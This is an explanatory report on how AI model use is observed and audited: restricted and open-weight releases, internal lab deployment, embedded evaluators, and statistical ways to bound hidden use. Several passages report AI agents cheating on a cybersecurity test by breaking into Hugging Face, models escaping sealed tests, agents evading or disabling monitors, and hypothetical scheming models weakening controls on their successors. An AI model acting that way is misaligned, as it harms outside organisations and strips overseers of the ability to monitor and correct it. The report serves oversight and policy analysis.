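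The public can still find some of these faults. Fable and Mythos share their weights, so a Fable user who notices that the model invents facts has probably found a fault in both. Faults stay hidden in the areas where Fable passes requests to another model, and mistakes there could do the most damage. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. If a Fable user falsely claims permission to attack a network, the classifier can still block the request. A dishonest employee of a vetted firm would face fewer barriers when telling Mythos the same lie, and outsiders cannot measure how often it would succeed.

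Developers could avoid much of this problem without releasing the model more widely. Testers need the restricted version, enough time with it and permission to publish. Giving a few dozen more testers this access would add very little to the risk of misuse. The strongest argument for restricting a model is that it keeps exploits from attackers, and that doesn't justify excluding independent evaluators.

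### Copies the developer cannot see

A developer that restricts access to Mythos or Astra still runs the model itself or through a cloud host. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the weights for anyone to download. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open-weight, and their Apache 2.0 licence lets people use, change and share them without having to report what they do.

To run a model on its own hardware, a company loads the model file into a server program. Employees' prompts and the model's answers stay inside the company's network, so the developer receives no record of the model's use. The website that hosts the file can count downloads, but one download may serve a single hobbyist or 50,000 employees, and people can share copies without downloading the file again.

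The developer's classifiers, stand-in models and account suspensions all work on its own servers, so a customer who runs the model on its own machines does not get them. Refusals trained into the weights do carry over, but the customer can weaken them with further training. Anyone can test the original model file thoroughly, which is an advantage over Mythos, but not the version a particular company uses if it has retrained the model, given it private instructions or connected it to internal tools.

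Under an *on-premises licence*, the developer keeps the weights confidential but lets the customer run the model in its own data centre. Google has offered its Gemini models this way since 2025, including in *air-gapped* installations, which have no connection to outside networks. The contract can require a connected installation to send usage totals or even text back to the developer, but with an air-gapped one the developer learns only what the customer chooses to hand over.

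In either case, the customer could keep a full record, usually at a gateway, a program that requests pass through on their way to the model and that can save each prompt with the user's name and the time. The gateway records only the requests sent through it, so an administrator with access to an open-weight file could run a second copy on another machine without its use appearing in the log.

Government use ranges from ordinary cloud services to sealed networks. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* that verified public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon's cloud for American government work. According to unwire.hk, GovCloud is the first region where approved customers can use Mythos for work covered by US arms-export rules. Amazon still runs the machines there,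 so someone other than the agency could keep a record.

On a classified network, the agency and its cleared contractors would normally hold any logs, and outside researchers could not ask to see them. The models may also differ from public ones. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national-security customers that refuse less often when handling classified material and that the public cannot test.

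Federal rules give outsiders some information about how civilian agencies use AI. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, told agencies to monitor their high-impact AI systems and publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, with exceptions for national security. An inventory entry can show that an agency uses a model to sort benefit claims, but not what its staff typed into the model.

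| Arrangement | What the developer receives | Who could keep a full log | What an outsider can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release on the developer's platform | The requests, unless the contract limits this | The developer or the customer | The general version, which may hand sensitive requests to another model |
| Restricted release in a government cloud | What the cloud host passes on under the contract | The cloud host or the agency | The general version |
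| On-premises licence, connected | Whatever the contract requires | The customer | The developer's public service, if it offers the same model |
| On-premises licence, air-gapped | Nothing automatically | The customer | The developer's public service, if it offers the same model |
| Classified network | Little or nothing, unless its staff have clearance | The agency and its cleared contractors | Possibly no version of the model |
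| Open weights on private hardware | Nothing | The customer | The original file, but not the customer's changes |

These arrangements also differ in what a developer can do after it discovers a problem. It can suspend a partner's access to a restricted model within minutes, and a cloud host can withdraw a model altogether, as AWS did in June. If the model runs in an air-gapped data centre, the developer has to rely on the customer to switch it off. A developer cannot recall open weights once it has released them, even if it learns that someone is using a copy for an attack.

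## Use of models inside the laboratories

A developer can monitor its own staff's use of a model more closely than anyone else's, because it runs the machines, employs the users and can keep every log. If the model is unreleased, outsiders have no public version to test. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define *internal deployment* as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Writing for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, they expected companies to keep more of their best models in-house.

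### Why companies keep models in-house

Developers test every new model internally, and they often keep it in-house longer because it is useful there. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and a model that does part of their work helps the company build the next one sooner. Stix and colleagues argue that using models this way could eventually be worth more than selling access to them. They also expect competition to encourage secrecy, since a company racing to build human-level AI has little reason to let rivals use its best model.

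Companies also delay some releases out of caution. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a program that imitates voices, in late 2022 but held back a public version until early 2024, and did safety research with the prototype in the meantime. A long delay before release is therefore not by itself evidence of concealment.

OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022 the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which was released half a year later. Some models may never be released. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, plans a single product, a "safe superintelligence", so any models it builds before then will probably stay internal.

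The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three more recent models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026 and had released none by early November, so Model 2 had been ready for at least three months.

### How much the companies use their own models

Most figures on internal use come from the companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic wrote that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The percentage does not show how many agents were running or what they had permission to do. OpenAI has described a goal rather than a measurement, and according to The Indian Express, it reports "strong progress"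 toward a model that can do AI research by March 2028.

METR, the non-profit that assessed Mythos 5.1, studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team examined data on computing power and staffing and the test results of unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times.

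METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the rough doubling of Anthropic's pace of progress, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the increase to AI. On that estimate, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for themselves. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain is not the company's. The two figures can still both be right. If AI makes a share *p* of the company's work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

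overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / 12)

The result is about 2 when *p* is 55%, because the other 45% of the work, such as waiting for a training run to finish, takes as long as before.

Released models alone showed less acceleration. Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5, a small public model, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's comparable figure was 1.9, and METR attributed the difference to data from unreleased models. The difference is small compared with METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models.

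Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would hand others "a roadmap". His argument is reasonable for the causes of the speed-up but weaker for records of what internal agents did, which would seldom teach a rival how to train a better model.

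### Risks that arise before release

According to METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, developers had modeled their safety checks on those for ordinary products. Carmakers crash-test a car before selling it because the people at risk are mostly those who will ride in it. Testing an AI model before release can reveal how customers might cause harm, but some dangers begin earlier. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, and employees can misuse a model that the public has never heard of. Even during training, an AI agent can pursue aims its developers did not intend, and might sabotage research or copy itself to outside machines.

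A check just before release comes too late for any of these three risks. If OpenAI had tested GPT-4 only in the last month before release, its staff would already have used the model for five months. Theft is the hardest of the three to undo, because a company can stop its staff from using a model but cannot take back a stolen copy.

Stix and colleagues add that the internal version may have weaker safeguards. Researchers often experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. An internal model may also have permission to read the company's code, change it and run the result. Companies have less incentive to make such a model safe because no customer will complain about it.

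In the main scenario, a model writes much of the code used to train its successor, which then does the same job more skilfully for the next model. As the amount of code grows, people review a smaller share of it. If the first model is *scheming* (covertly pursuing goals of its own), it could weaken the controls on later models before anyone outside the company knew it existed. Another concern is that a few people at one company could gain economic and political power unnoticed, in the extreme case enough to attempt a coup.

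Much of this was conjecture in 2025, and the paper acknowledged having no public evidence of what companies let their internal models do. Events have since supported the claim that harm can reach outsiders before a release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes this incident and others in which Claude models got out of supposedly sealed tests and into other organisations' systems. No customer started any of this activity. But because the incidents happened during tests, they are little evidence of how employees use the models every day, and they do not show that the loop has begun.

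Employees are the safest first users when a model's faults lie in what it tells them, because there are few of them, the company knows who they are, and a fault they discover hurts fewer people than one the public discovers. This is much less true of an agent with a network connection, because it can also harm people who are not its users.

Evidence on the most severe risks is so far only barely reassuring. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, as the company had claimed, but those models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In her view, Anthropic had already reached the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

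METR recommended that companies test models for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, forecast what the next model will be able to do, protect model weights, and monitor staff and agents. It also recommended that they publish their policies on internal use and protect whistleblowers. METR still considered testing before release necessary. It conceded that openness can conflict with security, since a secret model is a less obvious target for thieves.

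Stix and colleagues proposed more safeguards. Companies would extend their safety policies to internal use, test for scheming, and give access only to people who need it. A technical team would monitor use, and a separate board would decide whether to allow it. Companies would describe a model to selected government agencies before employees began using it, and would plan with those agencies for emergencies. Stix and colleagues pointed out that the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides already apply before anything reaches the market.

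METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning.

### What internal monitoring covers

OpenAI uses software to monitor the actions of its internal agents. The safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research tested this system between 21 July and 11 August 2026, soon after the Hugging Face attack. Each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report published by CNA, the researchers found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI later told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that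 affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

The results describe the system as of 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the test. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* mentions an October publication in which OpenAI described testing its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, some involving agents that tried to evade or disable the monitors.

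Tests for gaps in monitoring matter because coverage can be misleading when the monitored agent can adapt. If a monitor checks 99% of an agent's actions and misses the rest at random, an agent that takes 20 forbidden steps has practically no chance of hiding them all. If the agent learns which actions the monitor misses, it can fit all 20 steps into that 1%, and the monitor will catch none of them. A company that reports the share of its agents' actions it monitors therefore also needs to report how hard someone tried to find the gaps.

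### Laws that reach internal use

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed laws in the United States and the EU. A court could read "deploy" in most of them to include a company's own use, and a few definitions mention internal use explicitly.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers internal use. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

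The developer writes the summary, and the law does not require it to attach logs. The public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request. The three-month schedule is also slow compared with the pace of training at Anthropic, which finished training three models between July and October. A model that staff began using just after one summary could be in use for almost three months before the next.

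SB 53 also requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, which gives companies a reason to promise little. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accuses Anthropic of doing this by writing a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that sits alongside its older safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, Anthropic could break its stricter policy on internal use without breaking the law. The law gives some protection to employees who report serious dangers, as METR had recommended.

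New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to resemble California's law, so it should treat internal use similarly. However, it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, begin when a provider places a model on the European market. The Act exempts research and development before that point. Its recitals, which guide how courts read it, also exclude a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, provided the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. A model that never reaches the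 European market may fall outside the Act.

Lawsuits can reveal internal records when regulation does not. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI has not yet answered that allegation in court, but American civil procedure usually lets each side demand relevant documents from the other.

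### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes *embedded evaluators* as people who work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, follow decisions about it and talk to staff. Later that month, several companies also pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. These commitments are voluntary, so the evaluators have only the powers that a company grants them, unlike auditors appointed under a statute.

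Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The choice drew criticism because the two companies already had a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, while a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set a similar standard by listing independence among its requirements, meaning that evaluators hold no equity in Anthropic and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it still has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic satisfied.

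METR's arrangement with Anthropic, which began in October, comes closest to the original promise. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, states that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted text. The METR employees cannot access customer data, privileged legal material or the design of the models, so the arrangement covers internal use but not what customers do with Claude.

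OpenAI announced its programme with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project that includes checking whether models have tried to subvert their controls during internal deployment. The other organisations have different tasks.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access, except to customer data, privileged material and model design | No approval needed; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
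| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months: selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
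| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks: a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and selected alignment tests | Its own report, but no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will send its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public version will cover only released models, which limits what the public can learn about internal use in particular. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's, but it will disclose which requests OpenAI refused.

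Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale. She objected that no assessor in the programme could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If other employees approach Apollo's staff, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

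Three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed said that the company was retreating from Altman's promise of employee-like access. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He called the promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

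The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but noted that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had asked to study internal incidents but got a narrower assignment on one training run. Leaving out the incidents is a serious omission because tests cover only the problems that testers think of, and a record of past incidents would show how the safeguards performed in real use.

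The terms governing what outside evaluators can disclose have nonetheless improved since the summer. During the July pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page report for the company but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Apollo can now explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can also report when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, so readers will at least know that the evidence is incomplete.

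## Estimating use that outsiders cannot see

METR's six employees at Anthropic can examine how the company uses its own models, but they cannot see customer data. Outsiders cannot look up what customers do with Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, so researchers estimate it from partial evidence, such as developers' own summaries, traffic through intermediaries, payments, surveys and computing capacity.

### What partial coverage allows

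Suppose an auditor can examine a share *c* of all use and finds that a fraction *p* of it has some property, such as being an attempt at fraud. The auditor knows nothing about the rest. If none of the hidden use is fraudulent, the fraction for all use is *cp*. If all of it is, the fraction rises by the entire hidden share, 1 − *c*. The truth lies somewhere in this range:

*cp* ≤ true fraction ≤ *cp* + 1 − *c*

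If audits cover 60% of use and 2% of that use is fraudulent, fraud makes up at least 0.6 × 0.02, or 1.2%, of all use. If all the unseen use is also fraudulent, the share is 41.2%, which is the upper limit.

The range is as wide as the hidden share, whatever the auditor finds. Checking ten times as many visible conversations would make the 2% estimate more precise, but the range would still be 40 percentage points wide. To get the upper limit below 5%, the auditor would need coverage of about 97%.

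Only an assumption about the hidden use can narrow the range further. If *h* is the fraction of hidden use that is fraudulent, then:

true fraction = *cp* + (1 − *c*)*h*

People usually assume that hidden use resembles visible use, so *h* equals *p* and the answer is 2%. Anyone who applies a percentage from one product to AI use in general is assuming this. The assumption is reasonable if chance decides what the auditor sees, as in a random sample of all traffic, but it fails if people choose a channel because of what they want to do there. Someone who wants to make illegal images, for example, has a good reason to prefer a private app.

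A weaker assumption limits how much the fraud rates in hidden and visible use can differ. If fraud is at most five times as common in hidden use as in visible use, the upper limit on the overall fraud rate is 1.2% + 0.4 × 10%, or 5.2%. If it is at most ten times as common, the upper limit is 9.2%. The auditor still needs evidence for the assumed ratio, perhaps from an operator that let someone examine a small random sample of the hidden channels.

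Sometimes an auditor can plausibly assume whether fraud is more or less common in hidden use than in visible use, but not by how much. If fraud is at least as common in the hidden use, the range becomes 2% to 41.2%. If the hidden channels belong mostly to large regulated firms and fraud is no more common there, the range becomes 1.2% to 2%. Both ranges fit the same observations, so an auditor who publishes either one should also publish the assumption behind it.

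The auditor also needs to know *c*, which outsiders rarely do. If coverage could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, the range without further assumptions is 1% to 51%.

The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), part of a series on how people use Claude, gives a real coverage figure. Its sample of 1 million API transcripts from August 2025 came from customers who accounted for roughly half of Anthropic's first-party API use, meaning requests that go directly to Anthropic and not through a cloud company. About 44% of the transcripts involved tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs. With *c* at one half, the share of such tasks in all first-party API use lies between 22% and 72%. It is probably much closer to 44% than to either limit, but Anthropic does not explain in its note on the sample why the other customers were left out.

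### What developers publish about their own users

Developers have the most direct evidence of how their systems are used because they process the conversations. Anthropic built a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to study conversations without employees reading them. *Clio* (2024) compares it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched.

The tool has Claude read a sample of conversations and answer the same questions about each one, such as what task the user is working on. Software groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each cluster. The tool then drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Researchers receive the descriptions and the counts.

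OpenAI uses a similar method. Software removes personal details from a message, and a language model then sorts it by topic and by whether it concerns paid work. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues reported in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) that consumers sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. Work accounted for 27% of them, down from 47%. The total is an exact count for the consumer plans, but the team estimated the work share by classifying a random sample.

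The sample excludes users who said they were under 18, users who refused to let OpenAI train on their messages, logged-out users, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. It also excludes the business, enterprise and education plans. These exclusions are sensible for a study of ordinary use, and some protect privacy. But banned accounts probably include many of the people who misused the service, so the study cannot be used to estimate how common misuse is.

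OpenAI's newer figures still have the same gap between consumers and businesses. *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI warns that it probably under-represents business and technical use because it leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) includes a similar warning about work and education.

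Suppose the excluded accounts send 10% of all messages. If 27% of consumer messages concern work, the bounds formula puts the figure for all messages between 24.3% and 34.3%. It is probably near the top of that range, because businesses buy these accounts for work. The range is narrow because the excluded accounts' share of messages is small. But it is not obvious how to measure that share, because one instruction to Codex may start hours of work and still count as a single message.

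Results from one developer also don't carry over to another. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, compared with 33% of work-related conversations in an earlier study of Claude. They attribute the difference partly to the products having different kinds of users and partly to the Claude study excluding conversations with no link to a job.

Even within one company, a trend in one channel can mislead. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that since August 2025 the share of computing and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18% in Claude.ai, its chat product, and risen by 14% in its API. A researcher who could see only the chat product could have concluded that people were losing interest in coding with Claude, when many had moved to Claude Code, which uses the API. Claude Code also splits a job into many small requests, and Anthropic's system labels each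 one as a separate task, so part of the rise in the API comes from how tasks are counted.

The dates of a sample also affect its estimates. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday during the February week that Anthropic sampled. Anthropic now samples every day. In June, Anthropic (2026) showed that personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

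The June figures also cover only API traffic sent directly to Anthropic, so a bank that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock does not appear in them. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) are presumably missing as well, at least from any analysis that relies on stored text.

Coverage by country is just as uneven. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) compares countries' use of AI with how exposed their jobs are to it, for a panel of 141 countries. After the data were matched, figures were usable for 114 countries from Anthropic, 88 from OpenAI and 106 from Microsoft. Microsoft's figures draw on *telemetry*, the usage data that software sends automatically to its maker. OpenAI ranks countries by messages per person and omits those where it does not operate. The ranking shows which of two countries uses ChatGPT more per person, but not by how much. People who get around a national block are either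 missing from the figures or counted in the wrong country.

### Outside researchers and the developer's data

A developer that analyses its own users also chooses the questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a spring 2026 pilot in which outside groups at Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR chose them instead. Each group wrote questions for Anthropic Insights, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations. The company could review the work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that would help people break its rules, but it could not block unflattering findings.

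The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations it studied, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

This result applies to consumers. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the pilot used no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers. The Claude Code conversations that METR studied came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

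Claude sorts the conversations, and the researchers cannot read them to check its labels, a weakness that more data would not fix. The groups therefore tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare the labels with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative chat than Claude's traffic does, and some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions from the results because it suspected that the wording had caused the tool to sort conversations incorrectly.

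Estimates of harm are the most vulnerable to this kind of error. If a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even when nothing went wrong. Anthropic advises researchers to include an answer such as "nothing notable" and not to draw conclusions about harm from questions that lack that option.

Other features of the tool make harm look rarer than it is. If one conversation in 100,000 involved planning a serious crime, a sample of 250,000 would contain two or three, and the tool would drop a cluster that small to protect privacy. Anthropic also altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters it reviewed for each group. It shared most descriptions of misuse but withheld those that showed how users had got around its safeguards. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means the published data cannot show how often users get around the safeguards.

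In a limited test of the privacy protections, specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters and failed, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

### Routers, websites and payments

Some companies, called *routers*, pass requests between users and many different models. The best-studied router, OpenRouter, lets a developer send a request to any of several hundred models through one account, so it can compare rival models in a way that no single model developer can.

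*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that had passed through OpenRouter. A *token* is a piece of text that a model processes, on average about three quarters of an English word. The researchers used metadata such as the time, the model and the number of tokens, without reading any prompts. They found that open-weight models' share of the tokens had grown to about a third by late 2025, not counting copies that companies run on their own machines.

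OpenRouter used a classifier on about 0.25% of prompts to determine what people were using the models for. The classifier processed at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, and the sample included only users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. Users with the most sensitive prompts are the least likely to accept that offer. Aubakirova and colleagues were surprised by how much of the use was creative role play, whereas games and role play made up only 0.4% of messages in the ChatGPT study. Both findings can be correct because the two services attract different people.

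Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and one of its investors, the venture capital firm a16z, call the data representative of how people use language models, but the size of the market makes that doubtful. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) used OpenRouter's data to measure AI consumption and counted 380.8 trillion tokens over its whole sample. Google's products process more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens in a month, over eight times as many, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. A random sample of 380.8 trillion tokens would still be excellent evidence, but OpenRouter's users chose the service, and large firms often buy directly from a developer or a cloud company.

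The public rankings on OpenRouter's website also leave out apps that do not let it display their use. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) worked out which models each app used from lists of the top 20 public apps for each model. An app that kept its figures private could not appear, however heavily people used it.

Website traffic gives a rough idea of how many people use consumer chatbots. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT had more than ten times as many visitors as either Claude or Microsoft's Copilot in April 2025. Visitor counts exclude requests that programs send through an API, so this ratio is a poor measure of business use. A company's network logs can show that employees connect to a chatbot and how much data they send. Encryption hides the text, and an employee who uses a phone on a mobile network does not appear in the logs.

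Payment records show which organisations buy AI. Ramp, an American company that issues corporate cards, publishes the share of its business customers that pay for AI products, which was around 40% in mid-2025. Its customers are not a random sample of American firms, and the figure misses free accounts and software that includes AI at no extra charge.

Estimating use from spending requires knowing the price per token, which varies widely between models. For example, $1 million buys 200 billion tokens at $5 per million tokens, but 2 trillion at 50 cents per million. An outsider who doesn't know which models a company chose could be wrong by a factor of ten. Bills are more useful to someone who can compare them with the operator's log.

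### Asking firms and workers

Surveys can reach users of any product, including one that keeps no records, but their results depend heavily on who answers and how the questions are worded.

The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* noted in 2025 that nine in ten American businesses said they did not use it, although reported adoption among consumers and employees had reached 40% the year before.

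Part of the gap comes from the wording, since a manager may not think that tidying up emails counts as producing goods or services. Part of it comes from counting firms rather than workers. For example, an economy might have 90 firms with 5 workers each and 10 firms with 500 each. If only the large firms use AI, and 40% of their workers use it, then 10% of firms use AI but 37% of workers do (2,000 out of 5,450). Neither figure measures how much anyone uses AI.

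The person who fills in a firm's survey also may not know how employees use AI. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that 57% of employees admitted hiding their use of AI at work and presenting its output as their own. An anonymous survey of workers can therefore reveal use that a survey of firms or a company's list of approved tools would miss. The figure is still a minimum, because some respondents will not admit hidden use to a researcher either. Chatterji and colleagues also give bias in self-reports as a reason to prefer data from the service itself.

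A technique called randomised response can reduce this bias. Each person secretly tosses a coin. Anyone who gets heads answers "yes", and anyone who gets tails answers truthfully, so a "yes" reveals nothing about the person who gave it. If *q* is the true share of people with unapproved use, the expected share of "yes" answers is:

share answering "yes" = 1/2 + *q*/2

If 650 of 1,000 workers answer "yes", the estimate of *q* is 30%. The privacy makes this estimate less precise, with a 95% interval of about 6 percentage points either side, compared with about 3 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. The method also depends on people trusting the procedure and following it, and some who get heads will refuse to say "yes".

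Only a developer can link people's survey answers to their actual use of its AI, which would show how far their accounts can be trusted. In its June report, Anthropic linked about 9,700 survey responses to the respondents' Claude sessions. In most occupations, respondents said that AI could do a larger share of their tasks than Anthropic had seen Claude doing. Anthropic suggests that the survey reached people who use AI more than others in the same occupation, and that not everyone in an occupation does every task. Respondents may also use rival products, and Anthropic cannot see that use.

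The sample was far from representative. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, which account for 4% of American jobs, and 12% were women. Statisticians can give more weight to under-represented groups, but weighting doesn't help if the women who answered use Claude differently from those who didn't.

### Traces in public documents

People who write with AI in private often publish the result, and the wording can give it away. Language models overuse certain words, so researchers can compare how often those words appear with how often they would have appeared without AI:

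minimum share of AI-assisted documents = observed share containing the words − expected share

Suppose that a group of telltale words appeared in 30% of scientific abstracts before chatbots became popular, and that the share would have stayed at 30% on the existing trend. If the words now appear in 42%, AI helped to write at least 12% of abstracts. This is a minimum because AI does not always use the words, and a careful author may remove them.

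In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) used unusual increases in word frequency across more than 15 million biomedical abstracts to estimate that language models had helped with at least 13.5% of those published in 2024. The estimate required no cooperation from developers and covers every model, including copies running on private machines.

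To turn the minimum into a best estimate, researchers need to know how often AI uses the words. Suppose a word appears in 2% of documents written without AI and in 30% of those written with it. If it appears in 5% of all documents, the share written with AI is (5 − 2) / (30 − 2), or about 11%. If the word actually appears in only 15% of documents written with AI, the share is about 23%. Developers change their models every few months, so researchers have to keep remeasuring this rate. People also pick up words from the AI text they read, which makes AI use look more common than it is.

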